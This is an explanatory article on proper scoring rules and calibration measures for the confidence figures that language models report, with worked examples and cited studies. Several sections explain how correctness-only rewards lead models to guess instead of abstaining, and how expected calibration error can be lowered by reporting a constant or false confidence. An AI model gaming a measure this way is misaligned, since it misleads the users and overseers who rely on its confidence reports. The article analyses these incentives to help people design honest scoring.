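# Proper scoring rules and calibration penalties for the confidence that AI systems report

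## What is a stated confidence, and how can it be checked?

A stated confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI system reports that its answer is right or that an event will happen. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) may answer a history question and add that it is 80% confident. A forecasting system may put the chance of a particular election result at 0.35. People and programs that use a model's output rely on such numbers to decide which answers to check before acting on them.

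Stated confidences are useful only if they are related to how often the system is right. Developers can try to achieve this by scoring each stated confidence against the actual outcome and training the system on the score. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to each pair of stated confidence and outcome. Some scoring rules are proper, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best possible average score. Other penalties for bad confidence reports, including some that look more direct, lack this property.

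A single outcome can refute a stated confidence only if that confidence is exactly 0 or exactly 1. For example, a model might name the year of a treaty with a stated confidence of 80%. If the year is right, the result is consistent with 80%, but also with 55% and 99%. A wrong year would also be consistent with 80%, which allows for one failure in five.

Many reports of 80% confidence can be checked together. If each of a hundred answers really had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the number of right answers would have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). It would fall between 72 and 88 about 95% of the time, so fifty right answers would be strong evidence against that figure. Ten reports make a much weaker test, because six or fewer answers would be right about 12% of the time even if the 80% figure were correct.

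The test needs a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most current benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already supply both. They also reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

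The stated confidence is q. Checking gives the outcome, y, which is 1 if the answer was right or the event happened, and 0 if not. The success probability, p, which nobody observes directly, is the probability that the answer is right or the event happens, given the information the system has.

### Where a confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence from a model is to ask it to write a number in its reply. For instance, Kim and Kang (2026) asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

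A second source is the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assign each token a probability. Anyone with access to these probabilities can combine them into a confidence for the whole answer, but they measure how likely the wording is rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made this point in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* and tested GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, on questions such as naming any prime number below 208. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 46 such primes would be certain to answer correctly, but would give each prime a probability of only about 2%.

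Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts, across five models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the wording problem by having the model propose an answer and then reading off the probability it gave to that answer being true.

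The third source is a separate predictor, which can be a classifier or a probe. A classifier is a second model that learns from labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe is a small function fitted to the first model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the written probabilities of a forecasting model called EF-8B. When the model wrote 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The probe's figures were closer to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of 0.044 against 0.093 for the written ones, so the network evidently contained some usable information that the written probabilities did not reflect.

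These sources can disagree about the same answer, so a claim that a model "is well calibrated" means little unless we know which source was measured. The main subject here is the written number, which is the one that users and downstream programs see. Obtaining it requires no access to the model's internals, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did so for 15 leading models by prompting alone. But a model generates this number as it does any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that answers given with "80%" confidence are right 80% of the time. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* reports that the number's reliability depends strongly on how one asks for it.

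### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it reports with 70% confidence turn out to be right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, not of any single report. In the weather example from Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days given a 90% chance of snow.

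It is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The table shows the confidences that two models might give to ten invented answers, five right and five wrong. A real test would need far more answers, but the numbers in this example come out exactly, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Answer | Outcome (y) | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
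| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Two models each answer ten questions. Model A reports a confidence of 0.8 on five answers, of which four are right, and 0.2 on the other five, of which one is right. Model B reports 0.5 on all ten, and five are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model A's confidences help a user who can check only half the answers, because they show which five are more likely to be wrong.

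Model B lacks discrimination, which is how well confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. For Model A, 16 pairs are in the correct order, 8 are ties and 1 is reversed, so its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.8. For Model B, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

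The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, generally computed after grouping the reports into bins. Both models have an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can push its ECE toward zero just by reporting its overall accuracy every time, as Model B does. AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and not on their values. If Model A had written 0.99 wherever it wrote 0.8, and 0.9 wherever it wrote 0.2, its AUROC would still be 0.8, but its average confidence would be near 95% with half its answers wrong.

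Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives an extreme example of how two calibrated forecasters can differ. In a place where it rains on half the days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every evening. The other has a crystal ball, says 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, so Dawid also requires calibration within subsets of the days. If rain and sun alternate, checking only every second day exposes the first forecaster, because it rains on all of those days or on none of them. The same check can be applied to a language model. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer may be right 90% of the time in history and 50% in chemistry, a difference that the pooled figures would hide.

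### What the success probability is relative to

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that once an answer exists, the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. For example, if a model has written that 952 − 55 = 897, the answer is right, but a predictor with limited computation may be unsure of it even though the question contains everything needed to settle it. When the question is somebody's birthday, the uncertainty comes from limited information.

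So p depends on what the system knows. Dawid illustrates this with weather forecasting. One forecaster knows only whether it rained on earlier days, and another also has temperatures and wind speeds. Their probabilities of rain tomorrow will generally differ, and both forecasters can be right to give the probabilities they do. If both use their information properly, the second forecaster's probabilities will vary across the days when the first says 40%, but will average 40% in the long run. On this account, probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense even in a fully deterministic world, as long as the forecaster lacks the details that would settle the outcome. Similarly, a model can have different probabilities of success on the same question with and without a search engine.

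One problem is deciding how much of what the system knows should count. Lin and colleagues faced it when they trained GPT-3 to write confidences. Their target for each answer was the model's success rate on that type of arithmetic question. They acknowledge that this could give 10 × 10 = 100 a low target, because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. That target would be about right for two-digit multiplication in general but much too low for this question.

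Dawid goes further and denies that objective individual risks exist. One can use his test without accepting this view, because it compares forecasts with outcomes rather than with "true probabilities". Where "true confidence" appears as another name for p, it has only the relative meaning.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence

Developers train many current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, a program or another model scores it with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts toward behaviour that gets high rewards, whether or not the developers meant to encourage it.

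*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of this. GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question about which response was better.

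For mathematics and factual questions, a common choice is a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model stated. For example, a model might answer one question four times, giving two right answers with stated confidences of 95% and 55% and two wrong answers with 95% and 20%. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It therefore penalizes the wrong answer given with 20% confidence as much as the one given with 95%.

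Saying "I don't know" scores worse still. It always earns 0, while an attempt earns p on average, and p is above 0 whenever the attempt has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank and takes none off for a mistake. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under this scoring, even a random date, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

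Most tests that compare finished models have the same defect. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers simply as right or wrong. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a factual quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it attempts almost every question, but it gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

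This argument explains why models guess. It does not quite explain why they would write 95% beside the guess, because a correctness reward pays no more for 95% than for 20%. It leaves the number free to drift, and nothing in it corrects a bad one. (Damani and colleagues did find that such training worsened calibration on kinds of question outside the training set.)

Penalizing wrong answers reveals something about a model's confidence, but not its exact value. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when p, the model's probability of being correct, exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%, so whether the model answers shows only whether its confidence is above or below 75%. To get the exact confidence, the developer has to score the number the model states.

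Some writers define scores so that higher is better, and others so that lower is better. Here a score is a loss, so lower is better, while a higher reward is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stated confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The negative of this score can be used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

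## Which scoring rules are proper, and why?

The stated confidence that earns the lowest score on average depends on how often the answer is right. Write S(q, 1) for the score of a report q on a right answer and S(q, 0) for its score on a wrong one. If the success probability is p, the expected score is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, reporting q = p minimizes the expected score. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only report that does. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every report the same score is proper, as Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design*, but useless for training a model.

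The definition of a proper scoring rule assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. A person who dislikes risk may do better by reporting a probability that differs from their belief. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a calculation for a forecaster whose satisfaction is a quadratic function of the score. If that forecaster believes the probability is 0.9, they do best by reporting about 0.64. Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward, so the assumption is a reasonable starting point for models trained this way.

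### The Brier score

The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Multiplying out the brackets gives q² − 2pq + p, and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain q, so the stated confidence affects only the first. That term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The identity is useful because the developer can compare the stated confidence q only with an outcome of 0 or 1, not with p, so even a correct report of 0.7 scores 0.09 or 0.49. Over many answers, however, the average score equals the average squared gap between q and p plus an amount that does not depend on the reports. Training on outcomes therefore pushes q toward p much as training on p itself would, but with more noise.

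If p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1. Overstating by 0.2 worsens the expected score by 0.04, and overstating by 0.3 worsens it by 0.09.

The term p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A system with better information has success probabilities nearer 0 or 1, so it scores better than a system with less information, even if both report their probabilities equally honestly. For example, the invented Models A and B are equally well calibrated, but Model A's average Brier score is 0.16 and Model B's is 0.25.

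The same arithmetic appears in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), the paper that gave the score its name. Brier scored ten forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those from the modern formula. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to say 0.3 every time, which would score 0.42, while saying 0.2 every time would score 0.44. The modern formula gives 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, and 0.22, which is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1². The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, much better than any constant forecast.

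### Absolute error

The unsquared distance between stated confidence and outcome, |q − y|, is not a proper penalty. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. For a given p this is a straight line in q, so unless p = 0.5 it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, a report of 0.9 has 0.34, and a report of 1 has 0.30.

Absolute error therefore rewards false certainty. A model that learned to minimise it would report a confidence of 1 whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong, and 0 whenever it was more likely wrong. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe it as a loss for classification, because minimising it identifies the more likely outcome but not that outcome's probability.

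Nor will other powers do. Suppose that the penalty is |q − y| raised to some power r greater than 1. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the best report:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/(r − 1).

The two sides match at q = p for every p only if r = 2, and Buja and colleagues show that no other power gives a proper rule. When p = 0.7, the best report is 0.84 with a power of 1.5 and 0.60 with a power of 3. So a developer who cubes the error to punish large mistakes more heavily will end up with a model that understates its confidence on answers that are probably right.

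### The log score and the spherical score

The log score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected score therefore has its only minimum at q = p, which makes the log score strictly proper too. Reporting q instead of p raises the expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The corresponding term in the Brier identity is (q − p)².

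The spherical score represents the report as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q) and divides the probability given to what happened by the arrow's length. As a loss, it is 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer, with 1 − q in place of q in the numerator for a wrong one. If the true probabilities are represented by an arrow to (p, 1 − p), the expected loss is 1 minus the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. The score is proper because this loss is lowest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only at q = p.

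The table gives expected scores when the success probability is 0.7.

| Stated confidence (q) | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.238 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.300 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because a rule can be multiplied by a positive number, or have an amount added that depends only on the outcome, without changing which report is best. One entry is infinite because a model that states 1 has a 30% chance of an unlimited penalty, and clipping is one way to prevent this.

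When a question has three or more possible answers and the model assigns a probability to each, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose the score is a smooth function f(x) of that probability x. At the honest report, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must leave the expected score unchanged, because otherwise the move or its opposite would raise it. This requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) for any two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂. With three or more answers, x times f′(x) must therefore be the same for every x, which is true only for multiples of the logarithm. With two answers, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the condition is weaker and the Brier score also meets it.

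McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, thinks this settles the choice. In his example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails with a six and 0.2 to tails with any other number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Brier's original formula, which sums over all the possible results, gives Amy 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Under the log score, they do equally well. Bickel expects students who sit tests under such rules to find this kind of difference unfair. The example does not apply to a single stated confidence, where q fixes the probabilities of both outcomes.

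### Proper rules as tangents to a curve

Every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome corresponds to a concave curve (one that never bends upward, like an arch), and every concave curve with finite values gives a proper rule. This general result shows how many proper rules there are, which checking candidate rules one at a time would not.

If a scoring rule is proper, the expected score of the honest report, H(p), is a concave function of p. To see why, fix a report q and let p vary. The expected score of q, p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0), is a straight line in p that runs from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. No report's line can pass below H, because that report would then have a better expected score than the honest one at that p. The line for q meets H at p = q, so it is tangent to H there. H therefore lies on or below a tangent at each of its points, which makes it concave.

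The argument also runs backwards, which gives a recipe for making proper rules. Choose a concave curve H, draw its tangent at q, and read off the tangent's heights at the two ends:

S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. If the curve has no straight segments, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives these formulas for rewards, so its curves are convex, and proves a version for forecasts of any kind of quantity.

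For H(p) = p(1 − p), the slope is 1 − 2p, and the formulas give (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, which is the Brier score. At q = 0.9, the curve has a height of 0.09 and a slope of −0.8, so the tangent runs from 0.81 at p = 0 to 0.01 at p = 1. At p = 0.7, the tangent's height is 0.25, the figure in the table, and the curve's height is 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the expected penalty added by stating 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7.

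The arch H(p) = p − p³, which has a slope of 1 − 3p² and peaks to the right of p = 0.5, gives a different rule. Its tangents give a score of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ for a right answer and 2q³ for a wrong one. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.357 at q = 0.7, 0.425 at q = 0.5 and 0.457 at q = 0.9, so reporting the true probability still gives the lowest expected score. But this rule penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 1.458 and a right answer with 0.1 scores 0.972, whereas the Brier score is 0.81 for both. A developer who worried most about confident errors might want such a rule.

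The log score comes from the curve −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is Shannon's entropy, and the spherical score comes from 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls the curve H the "entropy" for every rule, and the gap between tangent and curve the "divergence".

For a scoring rule to be proper, the line for each report must be tangent to the curve of honest expected scores. A concave curve alone does not guarantee this. Under absolute error, an honest report of p has an expected error of 2p(1 − p), which is concave. The expected error for a report of 0.7 is a straight line from 0.7 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 1. Its slope is −0.4, while the curve's slope at p = 0.7 is −0.8, so the line crosses the curve there and lies below it at p = 0.6. A model with a success probability of 0.6 would therefore expect a lower error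 by reporting 0.7 (0.46) than by reporting 0.6 (0.48).

### Proper rules as averages over decisions

We can also describe the same rules in terms of the people who use the confidences. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is above some threshold t. This user loses t by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − t by ignoring a right one. With a threshold of 0.75, the user loses three times as much by acting on a wrong answer as by ignoring a right one.

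If the success probability is p, the expected loss is t(1 − p) from acting on the answer and (1 − t)p from ignoring it. The loss from acting is smaller exactly when p is greater than t. A user therefore makes the better choice when the reported confidence q and p are on the same side of the user's threshold t, and an honest report ensures this for every user. A false report harms only the users whose thresholds lie between q and p, and it raises the expected loss of each by |p − t|.

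One user's loss is itself a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, since any report on the correct side of the threshold does equally well. To get a strictly proper rule, add up the losses of users with every threshold from 0 to 1, giving those at threshold t a weight w(t). When the answer is right, the losses come from users with thresholds above q, who ignored it. When it is wrong, they come from users with thresholds below q, who acted on it. So

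S(q, 1) = the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from q to 1

S(q, 0) = the integral of t w(t) from 0 to q

Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome has this form, apart from constants that do not affect the best report. Such a rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score. (Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1, which gives half the Brier score, the same rule on a different scale.) When p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the report misleads users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. A user with threshold t loses t − 0.7, and integrating 2(t − 0.7) from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.04 again.

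A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. For a right answer, the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves the integral of 1/t from q to 1, which is −ln q. For a wrong answer, t cancels and the result is −ln(1 − q). The weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 101 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The log score therefore puts heavy weight on users who would act only when nearly certain and on users who would act at almost any confidence.

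The weight w(t) at each threshold t also equals minus the second derivative of H, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. For the curve p − p³ this is 6t, which rises with the threshold and explains why that rule penalizes confident errors heavily. Buja and colleagues use the same facts to show that the slope of the expected score at a report q is (q − p)w(q), whatever the rule. Under every smooth proper rule, the expected score therefore improves as the report moves toward p, and the rules differ only in how fast it improves at each point.

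Buja and colleagues propose the beta family, which covers many rules with one formula. Its weights are t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1), where the user chooses α and β, both above −1.

| α | β | Weight at threshold t | Resulting rule, up to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Brier score |
| 0 | 0 | 1/(t(1 − t)) | Log score |
| −½ | −½ | 1/(t(1 − t))^(3/2) | "Boosting loss" |
| 2 | 1 | t | The rule from the curve p − p³ |
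| Both very large and equal | | Nearly all close to 0.5 | Right or wrong side of 0.5 |

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Buja and colleagues found that a standard boosting loss corresponds to a proper rule that puts even more weight on the extremes than the log score does. The spherical score lies outside the family, and its weight, 1/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2), is greatest in the middle.

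When α and β are positive, the ratio α/(α + β) is the average position of the weight, and larger values concentrate the weight more tightly around that point. Setting α = 1 and β = 3 centres the rule on a threshold of 0.25. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, warn against concentrating the weight too much. With α = 30 and β = 90, the centre is the same and the rule is still strictly proper, but constant reports of 0.5 and 0.85 would get practically equal scores. A model trained on that rule would have almost no incentive to distinguish between them.

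### How the theory developed

Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" and "playing the system" instead of reporting what they thought would happen. Later writers generally credit him with the first proper rule, although Border finds his argument hard to follow. Brier showed that forecasters who give the same number every time score best if that number is the observed frequency, which is a narrower result than properness.

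The log score came soon after, in Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which proposed it as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. Border credits Good with the proof that the log score is proper. In 1956 John McCarthy stated, without proof, the general result about curves in a short paper. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Shannon had put the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.

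Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for ways to score educational tests so that a student could maximise the expected score only by reporting honest degrees of belief. They found the necessary and sufficient condition for this on questions with two possible answers, and a method for generating practically unlimited numbers of such scoring systems. They also proved the uniqueness of the log score for questions with more than two answers. Roby had introduced the spherical score in psychology two years earlier.

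In 1971 Leonard Savage made proper scoring part of the theory of subjective probability and gave his own account of the curve and its tangents, which he called "figurative". Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's theorem in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Border credits them with its full proof. Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's version rigorous.

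### What properness leaves open

Proper scoring rules agree on the best report, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect reports is better. Suppose again that the success probability is 0.7, and that one model states 0.5 and another states 0.9. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. The model that states 0.5 has the lower (better) expected log score, while the model that states 0.9 has the lower expected spherical score.

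The three scores disagree because they weight users' thresholds differently. A report of 0.5 misleads users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, and a report of 0.9 misleads those between 0.7 and 0.9. The Brier score weights the two groups equally. The log score gives more weight to the group with higher thresholds, and the spherical score gives more to the group with thresholds nearer 0.5. Each result is correct for the population of users that the score averages over.

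Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities beats every other in the long run under any strictly proper rule, but that the ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on the rule, even with infinitely many outcomes. Every real model is imperfect, so anyone who ranks models by a proper score also chooses, perhaps unintentionally, which errors count most.

The effect of the choice of scoring rule on rankings varies widely in practice. Bickel compared the rules on five years of a Stanford midterm exam, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. The correlation between students' ranks under the quadratic score (the Brier score on another scale) and the log score was 0.991. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between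 the Brier and log scores. One forecaster ranked third by the Brier score and last by the log score because they often gave extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong.

Ten forecasters are too few to show how common such reversals are. The exam may also understate the problem, because the log score determined the students' marks and gave them a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

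## Why not penalise miscalibration directly?

If a model is trained to minimise ECE, it can often lower its penalty by reporting something other than p. ECE might still appeal to a developer who wants calibrated confidences, because it measures only miscalibration. Over many answers, honest reports of 0.7 would have an ECE close to zero, while their Brier score would be 0.21 on average.

### Two measures of calibration error

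Suppose that a model answers n questions. Let n(v) be the number of answers to which it gives a confidence of v, and let f(v) be the share of those answers that are right. Then

ECE = the sum over v of (n(v)/n) × |v − f(v)|

squared calibration error = the sum over v of (n(v)/n) × (v − f(v))²

For example, a model might state 0.9 confidence on 60 answers and get 48 right, and state 0.6 on another 40 and get 26 right. The observed frequencies are 0.8 and 0.65, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08, and the squared calibration error is 0.007.

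Both formulas use the share of right answers in a group in place of the unobservable p. That share is a good estimate of the group's average p only if the group is large, but a model that states confidences such as 0.71, 0.72 and 0.74 may use each number only once or twice. Evaluators therefore put nearby confidences into bins and compare the average stated confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there.

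Even a perfectly calibrated model will have a binned ECE above zero, because chance moves the frequency in each bin up or down and the absolute value counts both as error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) develops a way to measure the bias in such estimates, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an approximation of it. These corrections make ECE a better measurement, but ECE still does not reward a model for being informative.

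### The two parts of the Brier score

Among the answers with a stated confidence of v, the average of (v − y)² equals (v − f(v))² + f(v)(1 − f(v)). This is the Brier identity with the observed frequency in place of p. Averaging over all the groups gives

average Brier score = squared calibration error + the sum over v of (n(v)/n) × f(v)(1 − f(v)).

The second part is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it measures how informative the reports are. Murphy published a decomposition of this kind in 1973. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that meteorologists call the calibration part "reliability".

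Suppose p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The table gives the long-run scores of three ways of reporting confidence.

| Reports on the two halves | ECE | Squared calibration error | Second part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As with Models A and B, ECE gives the informative reports and the constant report the same score. It gives its worst score to reports of 0.8 and 0.2, even though they separate the two kinds of question perfectly and are only slightly too cautious.

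This can happen with real models too. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a popular image classifier and replaced all its confidences with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 images they had set aside. On 40,000 other images, this cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales a network's outputs by one fitted number, cut it only to 0.026. But the constant confidence raised the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.220. Accuracy was 85.14% in all three cases because neither method changed the labels the classifier chose. The constant would therefore look like the best method if only accuracy and ECE were reported, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only those two figures or close variants of them.

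### Why ECE can reward false reports

So far the constant report has only tied with the honest one, but on a finite set of answers it can do better. The penalty lacks a property that *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) named truthfulness. A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimise their expected penalty by reporting them. This is properness applied to a whole set of reports at once.

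*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows how badly ECE can fail this test. Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and we compute ECE without bins. An honest model states a different confidence on every question, so each confidence level has only one answer, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Every stated confidence is at least 1/3 away from both, so the honest model's ECE is at least 1/3 however many questions it answers.

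A model that always states 0.5 has only one group, so its ECE is the distance between 0.5 and its share of right answers. On average, that distance is about 0.04 for 100 questions and 0.004 for 10,000. A model that always states 0.51 is miscalibrated, but it would still have a lower ECE than the honest model.

When every answer has its own group, ECE is the average absolute error, which is not a proper penalty. The honest model's expected ECE in this example is about 0.48.

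Binning helps the honest model but does not remove the problem. In any bin, the number of answers multiplied by the gap is the absolute value of the total of q − y in that bin. Binned ECE is therefore

(1/n) × the sum over bins of |the total of q − y in the bin|.

If the model instead stated its average confidence every time, there would be one bin, and the ECE would be 1/n times the absolute value of the grand total. A sum of absolute values is always at least the absolute value of the sum. So replacing every report with the average never raises binned ECE, whatever the outcomes, and lowers it whenever one bin is overconfident and another underconfident. Hartline and colleagues prove the same result for the squared version and for several newer calibration measures that avoid bins.

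*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how large an advantage a constant forecast of 0.5 has over an honest model when the success probabilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. With n questions and m bins, the honest model's calibration error due to chance is of the order of √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for the constant forecast. With 1,000 questions and ten bins, that is roughly 0.03 for the honest model and 0.01 for the constant forecast.

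Using fewer bins narrows this difference, but wide bins can hide real errors. With only one bin, a model that stated 0.1 wherever p was 0.9, and 0.9 wherever p was 0.1, would have an ECE near zero if the two kinds of question were equally common.

### A calibration measure that rewards honesty

A useful calibration measure should also be complete and sound. It is complete if its expected value approaches zero for every calibrated model as the number of answers grows, and sound if that value stays above zero for every miscalibrated model. The Brier score is truthful but not complete. Binned ECE can be complete and sound if the number of bins grows slowly enough with the number of answers, but it is not truthful.

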